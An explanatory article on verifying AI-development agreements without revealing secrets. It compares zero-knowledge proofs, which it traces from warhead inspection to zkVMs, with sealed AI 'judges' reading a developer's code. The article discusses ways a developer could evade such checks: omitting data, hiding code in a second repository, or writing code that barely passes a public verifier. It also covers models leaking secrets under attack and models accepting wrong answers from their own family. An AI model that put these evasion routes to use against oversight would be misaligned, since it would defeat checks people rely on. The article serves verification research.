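# AI judgments and zero-knowledge proofs for confidential compliance checking

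## Two ways to check compliance without revealing secrets

Confidential compliance checking means showing that someone follows a rule while keeping the evidence secret. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), an ISO/IEC international standard on the subject, gives the example of a nightclub guest who must show the doorman that she is old enough without revealing her address. On a much larger scale, a state may have to show that its nuclear warheads are real without disclosing how to build one. In each case, the inspected party holds the evidence and must show compliance, while the inspecting party needs assurance but is not allowed to see the evidence.

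Agreements about AI development would put states and companies in the same position. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same. The evidence needed to check compliance consists largely of models, training data and code, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. Sending a person to read it does not help much. An inspector from the inspecting side would take home what she learned, and that side would not trust an inspector picked by the developer. Even a neutral expert would remember what she read, and no procedure can erase her memory. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review of warhead inspection, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues count information as handed over even if the inspector only looks at it.

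To make this concrete, take a hypothetical AI developer bound by an agreement with two clauses:

- **Clause A.** No training run may use more than a fixed number of operations (the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs).
- **Clause B.** No code in the developer's repository may be intended to train a model to do AI research on its own.

The evidence for clause A is a set of training logs, and for clause B it is the whole codebase. Rules similar to clause A appear in the literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a ceiling on training computation among its three example goals because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for its risk. As Baker and colleagues point out, whether such a rule achieves its purpose is a separate question, and a perfect check of clause A would not answer it.

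### The warhead protocol

The problem first arose in arms control. Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could count by their silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to tell real warheads from dummies, and a measurement good enough to do so would reveal design secrets.

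The traditional remedy is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the sensitive measurement, analyzes it and shows only a green or red light. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain why such instruments are hard to agree on. The host, who owns the warheads, must make sure the instrument leaks nothing, while the inspector must make sure it works as designed and the light reflects a genuine measurement. Whoever had the instrument last could have tampered with it, and it usually stays with the host.

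Their alternative, which they developed further in a 2014 article in *Nature*, is never to record the secret. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* illustrates the idea with a simple example. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, N, without telling him N. She puts 100 − N marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both hold 100, he has learned nothing about N. If the cups held different numbers, Alice could get 100 in both buckets only by filling the buckets differently too and guessing in advance which cup Bob would assign to which, and she would guess wrong half the time.

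*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the real protocol, which uses neutrons instead of marbles. A warhead in a neutron beam casts a shadow, which must be kept secret. With the inspector out of the room, the host preloads sets of detectors with the complement of a reference warhead's shadow, so that preload and shadow add up to a fixed count, N_max, the count that the beam would produce with nothing in its way. The inspector randomly assigns the detector sets to the reference warhead and the items under inspection before the beam is turned on. If an item matches the reference, every detector reads N_max, give or take statistical noise. The inspector could have generated such a pattern herself with a random number generator, so seeing it teaches her nothing. If an item does not match, an image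 remains that reveals part of the preload. A host who cheats therefore risks exposing his own secrets, which the experimenters regard as a possible deterrent.

The assurance this gives grows with the number of rounds and the number of items. With one reference and one test item, a cheating host escapes a single round with probability 1/2, and slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) considers 25 items compared with one reference. A host with a single fake then has a 96% chance of being caught in one pass, because the fake's special detector set is assigned to the fake only once in 26 assignments. Real detectors are noisier than this calculation assumes. If a mismatched item passes with probability 0.1 and there are ten items in all, the host escapes through a lucky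 assignment with probability 0.1, or through a lucky measurement after an unlucky assignment with probability 0.9 × 0.1, for a total of 0.19.

The 2016 experiment used stacks of aluminum and steel cubes under a hood in place of warheads, with seven detectors and an N_max of about 1,200. The matching stack's counts scattered around N_max as chance predicts. Swapping the cubes from left to right, adding a steel cube, or removing one was detected with very high confidence. The subtlest change, replacing a steel cube with an aluminum one, gave a p-value of 0.013, and the experimenters suggested a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small. The experiment is a good proof of principle, but the method still has to be demonstrated on actual warheads.

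### Three properties

The warhead protocol is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s for mathematical statements. The inspected party is the prover, and the inspecting party is the verifier. Three properties define such a proof. The first two formulas below follow Thaler's standard textbook, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022), and the third follows Philippe, Barak and Glaser.

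- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, Pr[verifier accepts] ≥ 1 − δ_c. An honest prover almost always passes.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, then whatever the prover does, Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ δ_s. A cheating prover almost never passes.
- **Zero knowledge.** For any two secrets X and X′ that both satisfy the condition, the verifier's observations Y have the same distribution: Y|X = Y|X′. The verifier cannot tell one compliant secret from another.

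The number δ_s is the soundness error. For the third property, zero knowledge, cryptographers usually also require that someone without the secret be able to produce observations with the same distribution unaided. The flat field of N_max counts also meets this requirement.

Each guarantee protects only a party that follows the protocol. A verifier who lets the prover guess her random choices, for example, loses the protection of soundness. A prover who departs from the protocol may leak secrets, as the host with the fake warhead does.

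Repetition quickly reduces the soundness error. A cheater who passes one round with probability 1/2 passes twenty independent rounds with probability (1/2)^20, less than one in a million. Sandia's reviewers doubt that much repetition is practical in arms control, since each neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. Computers can run many rounds, and according to Thaler, designers of cryptographic systems choose parameters that make the error extremely small, for instance below 2^−128.

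### Witnesses, commitments and short proofs

In the digital setting, the statement is about data, and the condition must be a predicate, which is a condition exact enough for a computer to evaluate as true or false. The secret data that make the statement true are called the witness. In an example from NIST, the US standards agency, someone uses a public number N as a signing key. The statement is that N is a valid key, and the witness is the pair of secret primes whose product is N. For clause A, the predicate could be that no run recorded in the training logs exceeds the permitted number of operations, and the witness would be the logs.

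Marleau and colleagues describe a small digital proof that uses a random choice, as the warhead protocol does. Alice knows the secret prime factors of a large number N, which let her take square roots modulo N (that is, among the remainders after division by N). This is very hard for anyone else.

1. Bob picks a number x and sends Alice its square, s = x² mod N.
2. Alice picks a random r and sends back two numbers, r² and r²·s, both modulo N.
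3. Bob chooses one of the two and asks for its square root.
4. Alice answers with r or with r·√s, and Bob squares the answer to check it.

Either answer alone looks random and is useless to Bob. Both together would give him √s, and with a few well-chosen square roots like this he could work out the factors, so he gets only one answer per round. An impostor can prepare for either request but not both, so she has a 1/2 chance of being caught in each round.

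Alice has to send her two numbers before she hears Bob's choice. Cryptographers generalize this with commitments. A commitment is a short value that the inspected party computes from its data and publishes in advance. It has to hide the data from everyone else and bind the party to them, so that the party cannot later produce different data that fit the same value. A common method is to run the data and some random padding through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. In the warhead protocol, the covered, preloaded detectors serve as the commitment. The AI developer could publish a commitment to its training logs at the end of every month. A proof about clause A would then refer to the logs behind that published value, and the developer could not substitute logs that looked more compliant once a question came up.

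The square-root exchange needs Bob online, and it convinces only Bob, because he could have made up any transcript he shows to a third person. A zkSNARK, or zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, removes both restrictions. As Thaler explains the term, "succinct" means that the proof is short, and "non-interactive" means that it consists of a single message. An "argument" is slightly weaker than a "proof" because convincing arguments for false statements may exist, provided that finding one would take exorbitant computing power. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must actually possess the witness. This requirement matters because, for many hash functions, every possible output has some input, so proving that an input exists would not show that the prover has one.

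The Fiat–Shamir technique, a standard way to remove the interaction, replaces the verifier's random choice with a hash of the prover's first message. The prover cannot predict that hash before fixing the message, so she gains nothing by computing it herself. Many zkSNARKs built this way can convince anyone who receives a copy of the proof. For treaties, this is an advantage over classical, deniable zero-knowledge proofs. Sandia's reviewers noted that third parties in arms control may want evidence that the host and inspector have not colluded, and a transcript that Bob could have invented does not provide it.

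zkSNARKs are also general-purpose, in the sense that the same machinery applies to arbitrary computations. Early designs would have taken a prover trillions of years even for short programs. Those of the last decade or so are practical for many tasks, though still costly for the prover.

### The AI judge

Zero-knowledge proofs require a precisely defined predicate, but clause B depends on what a piece of code is intended to do, which is hard to express as one. The other approach is to have an AI system read the code. Scher and Thiergart suggested that a mutually trusted AI system could verify complex properties in zero-knowledge fashion, though this would need favorable developments in AI technology. Researchers have since developed a version of this idea called Trusted Capable Model Environments. An AI judge would check clause B roughly as follows.

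1. The two sides agree on a model, down to the exact weights (the numbers that training produced) and the software that runs it. Each keeps a hash of the package, so that it can recognize the same package later.
2. They agree on the wording of a question, such as whether any file in the repository is intended to train a model to do AI research on its own, and on the permitted answers.
3. The developer publishes a commitment to its repository and loads the repository into a sealed environment, which has no outgoing connection except a narrow channel for the answer.
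4. The model reads the code and answers. Only the verdict leaves, usually a yes or a no. The model's reasoning stays inside, since it might quote the code.
5. The environment erases the repository and everything the model wrote while working on it.

This is an information barrier with a much better reader inside, and the literature on warhead verification already contains a good part of its theory. Philippe, Barak and Glaser treat a barrier that both sides trust as a trusted third party. They observe that a barrier with a single-bit output can count as a zero-knowledge proof, because every compliant item produces the same green light. An AI judge also qualifies, as long as it passes all compliant evidence. But if it raises false alarms on certain kinds of innocent code, an alarm reveals a little about the code it read.

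The same three authors also saw a danger in the single bit. A malicious inspector could build the box to answer a different question from the agreed one, and the host couldn't tell from the light. In their proposed defense, the inspector supplies the box, and the host takes possession of it, runs the inspection and commits to the result. The host then takes the box apart and releases the result only after confirming that the box answered only the agreed question. For an AI judge, the corresponding precaution is to fix the model and the question in advance and let both sides examine them. The possible disclosure also grows with the number of questions, because each yes-or-no verdict can reveal at most one bit, but a thousand verdicts on carefully chosen questions could reveal up to a thousand bits.

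An AI judge can judge a violation compliant (a false pass) or judge compliant conduct a violation (a false alarm). These correspond to the soundness and completeness errors of a proof system, but unlike with a proof system, nobody can derive the AI judge's error rates from a theorem.

The sealed environment would most likely be a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a running program so that even the machine's owner, who controls the operating system, cannot read or alter what happens inside. A process called attestation lets the inspecting party confirm which program ran without seeing the data. When the program loads, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a private key built into the hardware. The inspecting party then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved package. ISO/IEC describes a similar use of TEEs to generate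 the public parameters that some proof systems need, in which a TEE on an untrusted party's machine outputs the parameters and erases its internal state. Scher and Thiergart point to the Confidential Computing feature of NVIDIA's AI chips, which could restrict a chip to code that both sides have approved while neither gains access to the other's sensitive data. They doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. The private key is an obvious target, since whoever extracts it can sign a false report. Baker and colleagues also list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of such on-chip features, so both sides would need to trust the chip's manufacturer. A cryptographic proof of the model's computation could in principle replace some of the TEE's functions.

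### Genuine and complete data

Both methods check only the data that the inspected party supplies. If the developer leaves one enormous training run out of its logs, a zero-knowledge proof for clause A will still be valid, because the committed logs stay under the limit. If the developer keeps the forbidden code in a second repository, the AI judge will read only the first and correctly find nothing. A commitment prevents the developer from substituting other data later, but it doesn't ensure that the data was accurate when the developer published the commitment.

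The warhead protocol has this gap. It shows that the items match one another, but Marleau and colleagues note that every item a host declares could match and still be equivalent to an empty container. The inspector therefore needs at least one reference warhead that she has other reasons to trust. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking it from an active delivery system of her choosing, reasoning that a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. Sandia's reviewers add that someone must then maintain its chain of custody, because the protocol needs the reference at every later measurement.

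AI has no equally obvious counterpart to the missile on alert. Baker and colleagues split verification into checking that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Proofs and AI judges are tools for the first job. For the second, they discuss devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record a data center's power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to connect the two jobs by accounting for chip use. Inspectors track the AI chips, rerun a sample of the declared workloads in a data center that both sides trust, and check whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a violation.

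## Exact conditions and questions of meaning

The verifier of a zero-knowledge proof never sees the data. She can only check that a fixed series of small arithmetic steps turns the hidden data into the answer "true", so somebody has to translate the rule into such steps before a proof can begin. Bamberger, Canetti, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, call the result a verification program. The program is public, takes the secret as its input and outputs 1 or 0. For the signing key N mentioned earlier, it would take the two secret numbers, test whether each is prime, multiply them and compare the product with N.

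Most proof systems need the program written as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime p. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the claim as C(x, w) = y, where C is the circuit, x the public input, w the secret witness and y the output. Any computation of limited length can be written as an arithmetic circuit, though the circuit may be enormous.

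### Clause A as a circuit

For clause A, the public input consists of the limit L and the published commitment. The witness consists of the training logs and the random padding that went into the commitment. The circuit then does the following:

1. It hashes the logs and the padding and compares the result with the commitment.
2. It checks that every logged number of operations lies within a plausible range.
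3. It adds up the entries of each run to get a total S.
4. It compares each S with L and outputs 1 only if no total exceeds the limit.

The circuit can't compare S and L directly, because numbers modulo p wrap around and "smaller than" has no direct meaning there. Instead, the prover supplies the binary digits b₀, b₁, … of the difference L − S. The circuit checks that each digit satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … = L − S. Suppose the limit is 100 and the circuit allows seven digits. If a run has entries of 40, 30 and 25, the difference is 5, or 101 in binary, and the check succeeds. If the entries add up to 104, the difference is −4, which modulo p is p − 4, a number too large to write in seven binary digits, so the check fails.

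Step 2 is there for the same reason. Without it, a developer could bring the total back under the limit by logging an entry of p − 50, which acts as −50. The proof would still be valid, but it would prove the wrong predicate.

Even clause A leaves the parties to negotiate what "a training run" means. A developer might train a model up to 60% of the limit, save it, and continue under a new name for another 60%, which could count as two compliant runs or one violation. The parties could agree to count every operation that went into the final weights, including those used to train any model from which the run started. Once the logs record each run's starting point, checking compliance is still a matter of adding up the operations and comparing the total with the limit.

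One of the oldest ways to turn a circuit into a proof, from Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson in the 1980s, uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A graph has a valid 3-coloring if every point can be given one of three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. As Bamberger and colleagues explain, a computer can translate any verification program into a graph that has a valid 3-coloring exactly when some secret input makes the program output 1. A prover who knows the secret can work out the coloring. In each round, she shuffles the three colors at random and commits to the color of every point. The verifier picks a line, and the prover opens the commitments at its two ends. The verifier sees only two different random colors, so she learns nothing about the secret. If the graph has no valid coloring, at least one of its n lines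 must fail this check, so a cheater gets through k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/n)^k. For 1,000 lines and 20,000 rounds, that is about two in a billion.

### Clause B and its borderline cases

To do the same for clause B, the parties would have to replace three expressions with definitions a computer can evaluate. "Intended" could mean that the comments or design documents state the purpose, or that running the code raises a model's score on a set of research tasks. "AI research" could be a list of activities, such as designing networks, running training experiments and rewriting training code. "On its own" could mean working for more than eight hours without human input. These definitions are plausible, but each fails when applied to actual code.

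A developer might train a model by rewarding it for making other software run faster, and some of that software might happen to be AI training code. If rewriting training code counts as AI research, the definition covers a team that is building an ordinary programming assistant. But if the parties exempt general programming exercises, a developer can fill the exercises with training code and call them general.

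The eight-hour rule works no better. A developer who is training an automated researcher can evade it by having an employee press a key every seven hours. The rule also applies to a model that learns to tune a spam filter over a weekend, since tuning a filter means running training experiments.

The hardest case may be a test suite that a safety team built to find out whether new models have become capable of AI research. It contains research tasks and an automatic scorer. Connecting the scorer to the training program, which may take one line in a configuration file, turns the test into a way to train exactly what clause B forbids. A definition based on what the files contain would ban the safety test, and one based on stated purpose would allow any code labeled "for evaluation only". An experienced programmer would look at which programs call the scorer, what jobs the team has scheduled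 and what the engineers wrote to each other about it. The relevant clues differ between repositories, so nobody can list them all beforehand.

The parties could patch each loophole as they find it, but every patch has its own borderline cases. Because the verification program is public, the developer can study it and write code that barely passes.

### Trade secrets and sufficient reserves

Lawyers have run into the same difficulty. Bamberger and colleagues work through four versions of a trade-secret dispute in which neither side wants to show its files to the other. When the plaintiff accuses a competitor of stealing a customer list, a proof fits well because both sides can commit to their lists and prove that they have a certain number of records in common. If the list also contains notes about the customers, the parties must compare what the notes mean. An expert then has to set criteria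 for similarity, and the parties have to agree on an algorithm that applies them, before anyone has looked at the data. Comparing two secret computer programs works the same way but takes more expertise. If part of the list exists as handwriting and voice recordings, someone must first settle what the digital version is. In all four cases, the proof only supplies evidence, and the court still has to rule on whether the defendant misappropriated anything.

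They generally require unambiguous data and a human judgment that people can reduce to instructions for a program. They are fairly optimistic about private deals. Two companies can agree on a method for assessing how an algorithm is "intended to operate", even though the phrase calls for judgment, because they bear the consequences themselves. Public rules are harder. The US Federal Reserve requires banks to hold "sufficient" reserves, and a formula for that word settles a policy question that affects many others. An AI treaty is closer to the reserve rule, since a bad definition of clause B would endanger people who never signed the treaty.

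Having to be exact has some benefits. New York City's medical examiner used a forensic program called FST, which the regulator had approved without stating what it was approving. Employees of the examiner's office apparently decided for themselves whether the approval still applied after a bug fix. A commitment to the approved version would have forced the regulator to make that decision. But exactness also makes mistakes hard to undo, and Bamberger and colleagues recommend building in procedures for reopening the agreed rule when it gives an unforeseen result. Under a treaty, reopening the rule could take months of negotiation, and any loophole would stay open in the meantime.

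### Trusted Capable Model Environments

With an AI judge, the parties can leave the question in ordinary language. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and Google, sets out the Trusted Capable Model Environments (TCMEs) mentioned earlier. It starts from the aim of secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which several parties with private data x₁, …, xₙ compute an agreed function F(x₁, …, xₙ) and learn nothing else about one another's data. In the classic example, two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their fortunes. In a TCME, the millionaires would agree on a model, a prompt, an input format (32-bit whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"), and the model would compare their fortunes.

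A model can replace a trusted third party if three conditions hold. The environment must be stateless, so that the model retains nothing from one case to the next. It must also have explicit information flow control, which means that data enters and leaves the model only by fixed paths and that the parties can verify that the agreed model, prompt and constraints are in use. Finally, the model must be trustworthy and capable enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues considered all three conditions only partly achievable in early 2025. For example, the secure mode of the NVIDIA chips then available did not guarantee statelessness, so an operator would have had to switch the hardware off and on between cases.

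Their comparison with the cryptographic alternatives comes down to the following.

| | TCME | Multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Loosely defined tasks on private data | An exact function of several parties' data | An exact claim by one prover |
| Correctness rests on | The model's ability and trustworthiness | Mathematical assumptions, sometimes also parties that do not collude | The soundness of the proof system |
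| Communication | Grows in proportion to the input | Can grow more slowly than the input | Can stay constant |
| Computation | Running the model | Grows with the circuit | Grows with the circuit |

For a small, well-structured problem like the millionaires' problem, cryptography probably takes less computation than an AI model and is safer. The advantage shifts toward the AI model as the circuit grows, and a question like clause B has no hand-written circuit to compare with.

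One of their examples is nearly a confidential compliance check. A regulator wants to know whether a business protects its customers' data as promised, for instance by never storing passwords unencrypted, and the business wants to keep its software secret. They agree on a model and a fixed prompt, which tells the model to output YES only if the way the business stores private data would endanger customers after a break-in. The model can read the code and database but cannot change anything. It can output only YES or NO, and a YES goes to both sides.

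The prompt is short because it leaves "endanger" undefined. The regulator and the business can therefore agree to the same wording while expecting different verdicts, and they may not notice until a real case comes up. Testing the model together on invented cases beforehand would reveal some of these disagreements, but it would require some of the work of defining terms that the prompt was supposed to save.

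### The graph-coloring test

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a model on checking 3-colorings, a task that suits cryptography. They generated a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model of the time, to answer YES if a given coloring was valid and NO otherwise, without writing code. It was right 35% of the time. Its YES answers were right 83% of the time, but it recognized only 14% of the valid colorings. These figures imply that about 73% of the colorings were valid, so a program that always answered YES would have scored twice as well. In a compliance inspection, this would mean raising a false alarm on 86% of compliant cases and passing about 8% of violations.

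The prompt may have caused some of the errors. It specified colors 1 to 3 but gave an example with colors 0, 1 and 2, so a literal reader could have rejected valid colorings. Wording seems to matter even for an exact question. The model wrote a correct program for checking colorings more often than it gave a correct verdict.

Earlier studies have reported mistakes of this kind. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same color and claimed a line between them that was not in the graph. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) found that o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several newer reasoning models also invented lines when coloring graphs themselves.

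Models have since become much better at following exact steps. In a September 2025 test, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple steps a model could carry out in a single reply, and found 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. By comparison, the largest graphs in the coloring test had about 30 lines to check. A year later, Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the small open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a hash function, through 196 tool calls, each depending on the one before. A single wrong digit ruins the result, so a model that gets 99% of steps right would succeed only 14% of the time. At one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that finished were correct, although another 71 runs, some of them aborted development runs, never produced a result.

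No one in this group repeated the coloring check. The closest recent evidence on hard combinatorial problems comes from *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its 329 problems include graph coloring, but the model must find a solution or report that none exists, which is usually harder than checking one. GPT-5.5 solved 66.9% of them unaided and 80.9% when it could run Python programs. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning, went from 18.5% to 70.5%. *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs* (Yu, 2026) tested simpler exact calculations and found moderate accuracy with prompting alone and perfect accuracy when the model wrote a program and a computer ran it.

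*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied checking directly, using 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters and tasks that included Sudoku and matrix multiplication. Larger models were more accurate checkers. But models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or from a model of the same family. This is a concern if a model from the AI judge's own family wrote the developer's code.

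The 35% figure no longer reflects what models can do, but the advice that came with it still holds. When a condition is exact, the parties should have a program evaluate it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also grades colorings with a short program that checks every line of the graph, because a coloring can look convincing and still contain a single conflict.

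### The first implementation

Duddu and He built the first working system of this type in September 2026 (*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*). It runs language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters inside a TEE that spans an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. They are mainly concerned about participants who ask questions designed to make the model repeat someone else's secrets.

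The system has two defenses against leaking secrets. In latent adversarial training, an algorithm disturbs the model's internal activity in the way most likely to make it reveal a secret, and the model learns to withhold the secret anyway. A second model checks every answer before release and rewrites any in which it finds a leak. The system also pads answers to a fixed length so that nobody can infer anything from the response time. The TEE signs hashes of the model, the inputs and the output.

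Duddu and He tested the system with three base models on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding the categories that several private collections share, and answering questions from a private database. In the table, accuracy is an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Leakage is the share of answers that revealed a sensitive item, word for word or in paraphrase. The ranges cover the results for the three models.

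| Task | Largest loss of accuracy | Leakage under attack, before → after | Leakage when asked for hints or spellings, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private document | 0.02 | 59–100% → 1–3% | 49–66% → 2–5% |
| Shared categories | 0.14 | 49–100% → 2–4% | 15–64% → 3–4% |
| Private database | 0.03 | 80–100% → 0–3% | 67–100% → 1–5% |

The loss of 0.14 came from a single model, gemma-2-9b, whose score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The other losses are small compared with the variation between runs. On unrelated general-knowledge questions, the models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points. The defenses also take time. A plain answer about a document took 2 to 3 seconds, the check for leaks added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4.

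For the database task, the model reads every record in the same order whatever the question, so the computer's owner cannot tell which records were relevant. An observer's chance of identifying a relevant record fell from 63% to 5%. However, the reading time grows with the number of records, and Duddu and He consider the method impractical beyond about 100,000 records.

The leakage figures after the defenses are lower bounds, because a standard tool marked names, places, dates, email addresses and telephone numbers as sensitive, and anything it missed was not counted as a leak. This matters for AI developers because their most valuable secrets are methods, and a tool of this kind would not mark a training technique. The experiments also leave out side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from the hardware's timing or power use.

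The most useful finding for compliance checking may be that, before defenses were added, two of the three models revealed secrets in nearly every attack when they could answer freely. This is a strong reason to restrict an AI judge to yes or no. With a fixed question and a one-bit answer, most of the defenses become unnecessary. If the parties do train the judge to keep secrets, gemma's loss of accuracy suggests that they should test its judgment again afterwards.

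### Can meaning be formalized?

Shumailov and colleagues argue that nobody will ever fully prove an AI judge complete or sound, because human language is imprecise and the desired computation may not correspond to any mathematical function. Duddu and He similarly say that open-ended questions cannot be reduced to a circuit.

Strictly speaking, Clause B can be turned into a circuit without anyone defining "intended", if the condition is a particular model's answer. A neural network is a long list of additions and multiplications with some simple non-linear steps in between. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe how proof systems handle the non-linear steps by having the prover show that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table. The parties can therefore fix the weights, the prompt and the rule for choosing each word, and define a predicate that is true when this model, given the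 committed repository, answers "no". A computer can evaluate that predicate, and in principle the developer can prove it in zero knowledge, however much computation that takes.

The inspecting party wanted to know whether any of the code is intended to train an automated AI researcher, but the proof establishes only that a certain model answered "no". Gemini 1.5 Flash rejected 86% of the valid colorings it saw, and a developer with enough computing power could have produced a flawless proof that the model gave each of those wrong answers. With colorings, anyone can discover the error by checking the lines. Engineers can likewise compare the circuit for clause A with ordinary arithmetic and discover a missing range check. Clause B has no such independent standard, so one can only compare the model's answers with those of informed people, who will themselves disagree about the safety team's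 test suite.

The parties could declare the model's answer to be the rule, just as contracts sometimes make a named appraiser's valuation binding even if another appraiser would have chosen a different figure. The verdict could then no longer be mistaken, but the training that clause B exists to prevent would have the same consequences whatever the model answered. The developer would also have a strong incentive to look for forbidden code that the model passes.

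People can still answer questions that lack a formal definition. Courts decide every day what people intended, using standards no computer could evaluate. People accept the rulings partly because judges give reasons and the losing side can appeal. A sealed model's one-word output comes without reasons, so the two parties need another reason to rely on it. The obvious one is the model's accuracy on cases where they already agreed on the answer.

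## Whole codebases and training logs as input

A model that judges short test cases well still has to read the developer's whole repository, and a correct circuit for clause A still has to process every line of the training logs. With an AI judge, the parties pay for each word the model reads, whereas with a proof they pay for each computational step the verification program performs on the evidence.

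### Why every step costs

A circuit has no loops, so if a program runs the same ten instructions a million times, the circuit needs gates for ten million instructions. The prover must do cryptographic work for all of them. But according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), the verifier can check a short proof in milliseconds even if the original computation took hours.

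Engineers used to build a new circuit by hand for each application, which was slow and error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) is a reusable proof system for a simple processor, so that the parties can write the verification program in an ordinary programming language. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of these machines, divide them into layers for the instructions, the execution and the proof. In outline, a zkVM works like this:

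1. A compiler translates the program into the processor's instructions.
2. The prover runs the program on the secret data and records the state of the processor after every instruction. This record is the execution trace.
3. The zkVM turns the trace into equations. Some require each row to follow from the row before, and others require every read from memory to return the value last written there.
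4. The prover proves that the trace satisfies all the equations.

Proving time therefore depends mainly on the number of instructions. According to a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, proving one processor cycle took just under 100,000 cycles with the firm's own zkVM, Jolt, and about a million with competing zkVMs at the time.

More evidence makes a proof slower, even if the question is trivial, because the circuit has to hash all the evidence to compare it with the commitment. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that SHA-256, a common hash function, takes about 7,500 constraints (single equations in the circuit) for every 64 bytes, and that one GPU proves about a million constraints per second. At that rate, one GPU would take about 33 hours to tie one gigabyte of evidence to its commitment. Poseidon, a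 hash function designed for proofs, needs about a hundredth as many constraints, so the parties would benefit from agreeing to use it before anyone publishes a commitment.

### Proofs about programs

*Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis* (Fang, Darais et al., 2021) introduced a way to prove the results of static analysis, which examines code without running it, while keeping the program secret. The method follows the program using rough descriptions in place of actual values, such as "a positive number" instead of 7, so that one analysis covers every possible input. For a 2,000-line program, it took 1,738 seconds to prove the result of a control-flow analysis, which works out which parts of a program can run after which. The proof was 128 bytes long and took 1.4 milliseconds to check. For a 12,800-line program, a different proof system took 406 seconds to prove the result of a taint analysis,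 which tracks where sensitive data can end up, but the proof was 282 kilobytes long and took 66 seconds to check.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the program is public and the secret is an input that triggers a flaw in it. A security analyst can use the system to convince a software company that a flaw exists without revealing how to exploit it. The paper's proofs covered known flaws in three real programs.

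| Program | Instructions in the program | Steps executed | Multiplication gates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT (image converter) | 3,000 | 5,000 | 27 million | 3 min 40 s |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 24,000 | 79,000 | 673 million | 1 h 22 min |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 17 billion | 36 h 45 min |

The flaw in OpenSSL was Heartbleed, discovered in 2014. A client could send a server a short message to echo but overstate its length, and the server would fill the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, including passwords. The proof required the two sides to exchange 460 gigabytes of data. Across the three programs, each executed step took between about 5,000 and 13,000 gates.

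zkVMs have become much faster since then, largely because blockchain companies want short proofs that they processed transactions correctly. Ethproofs (2025), a site that tracks proofs of blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, recorded a fivefold fall in proving time and a fifteenfold fall in cost over nine months. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* reported on a system that proved 93% of blocks in under 12 seconds on 200 GPUs. By July 2026, four GPUs were enough. Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, gives an average of 5.0 seconds per block for OpenVM, a zkVM from the company Axiom, and 99% of blocks took no more than 9.7 seconds.

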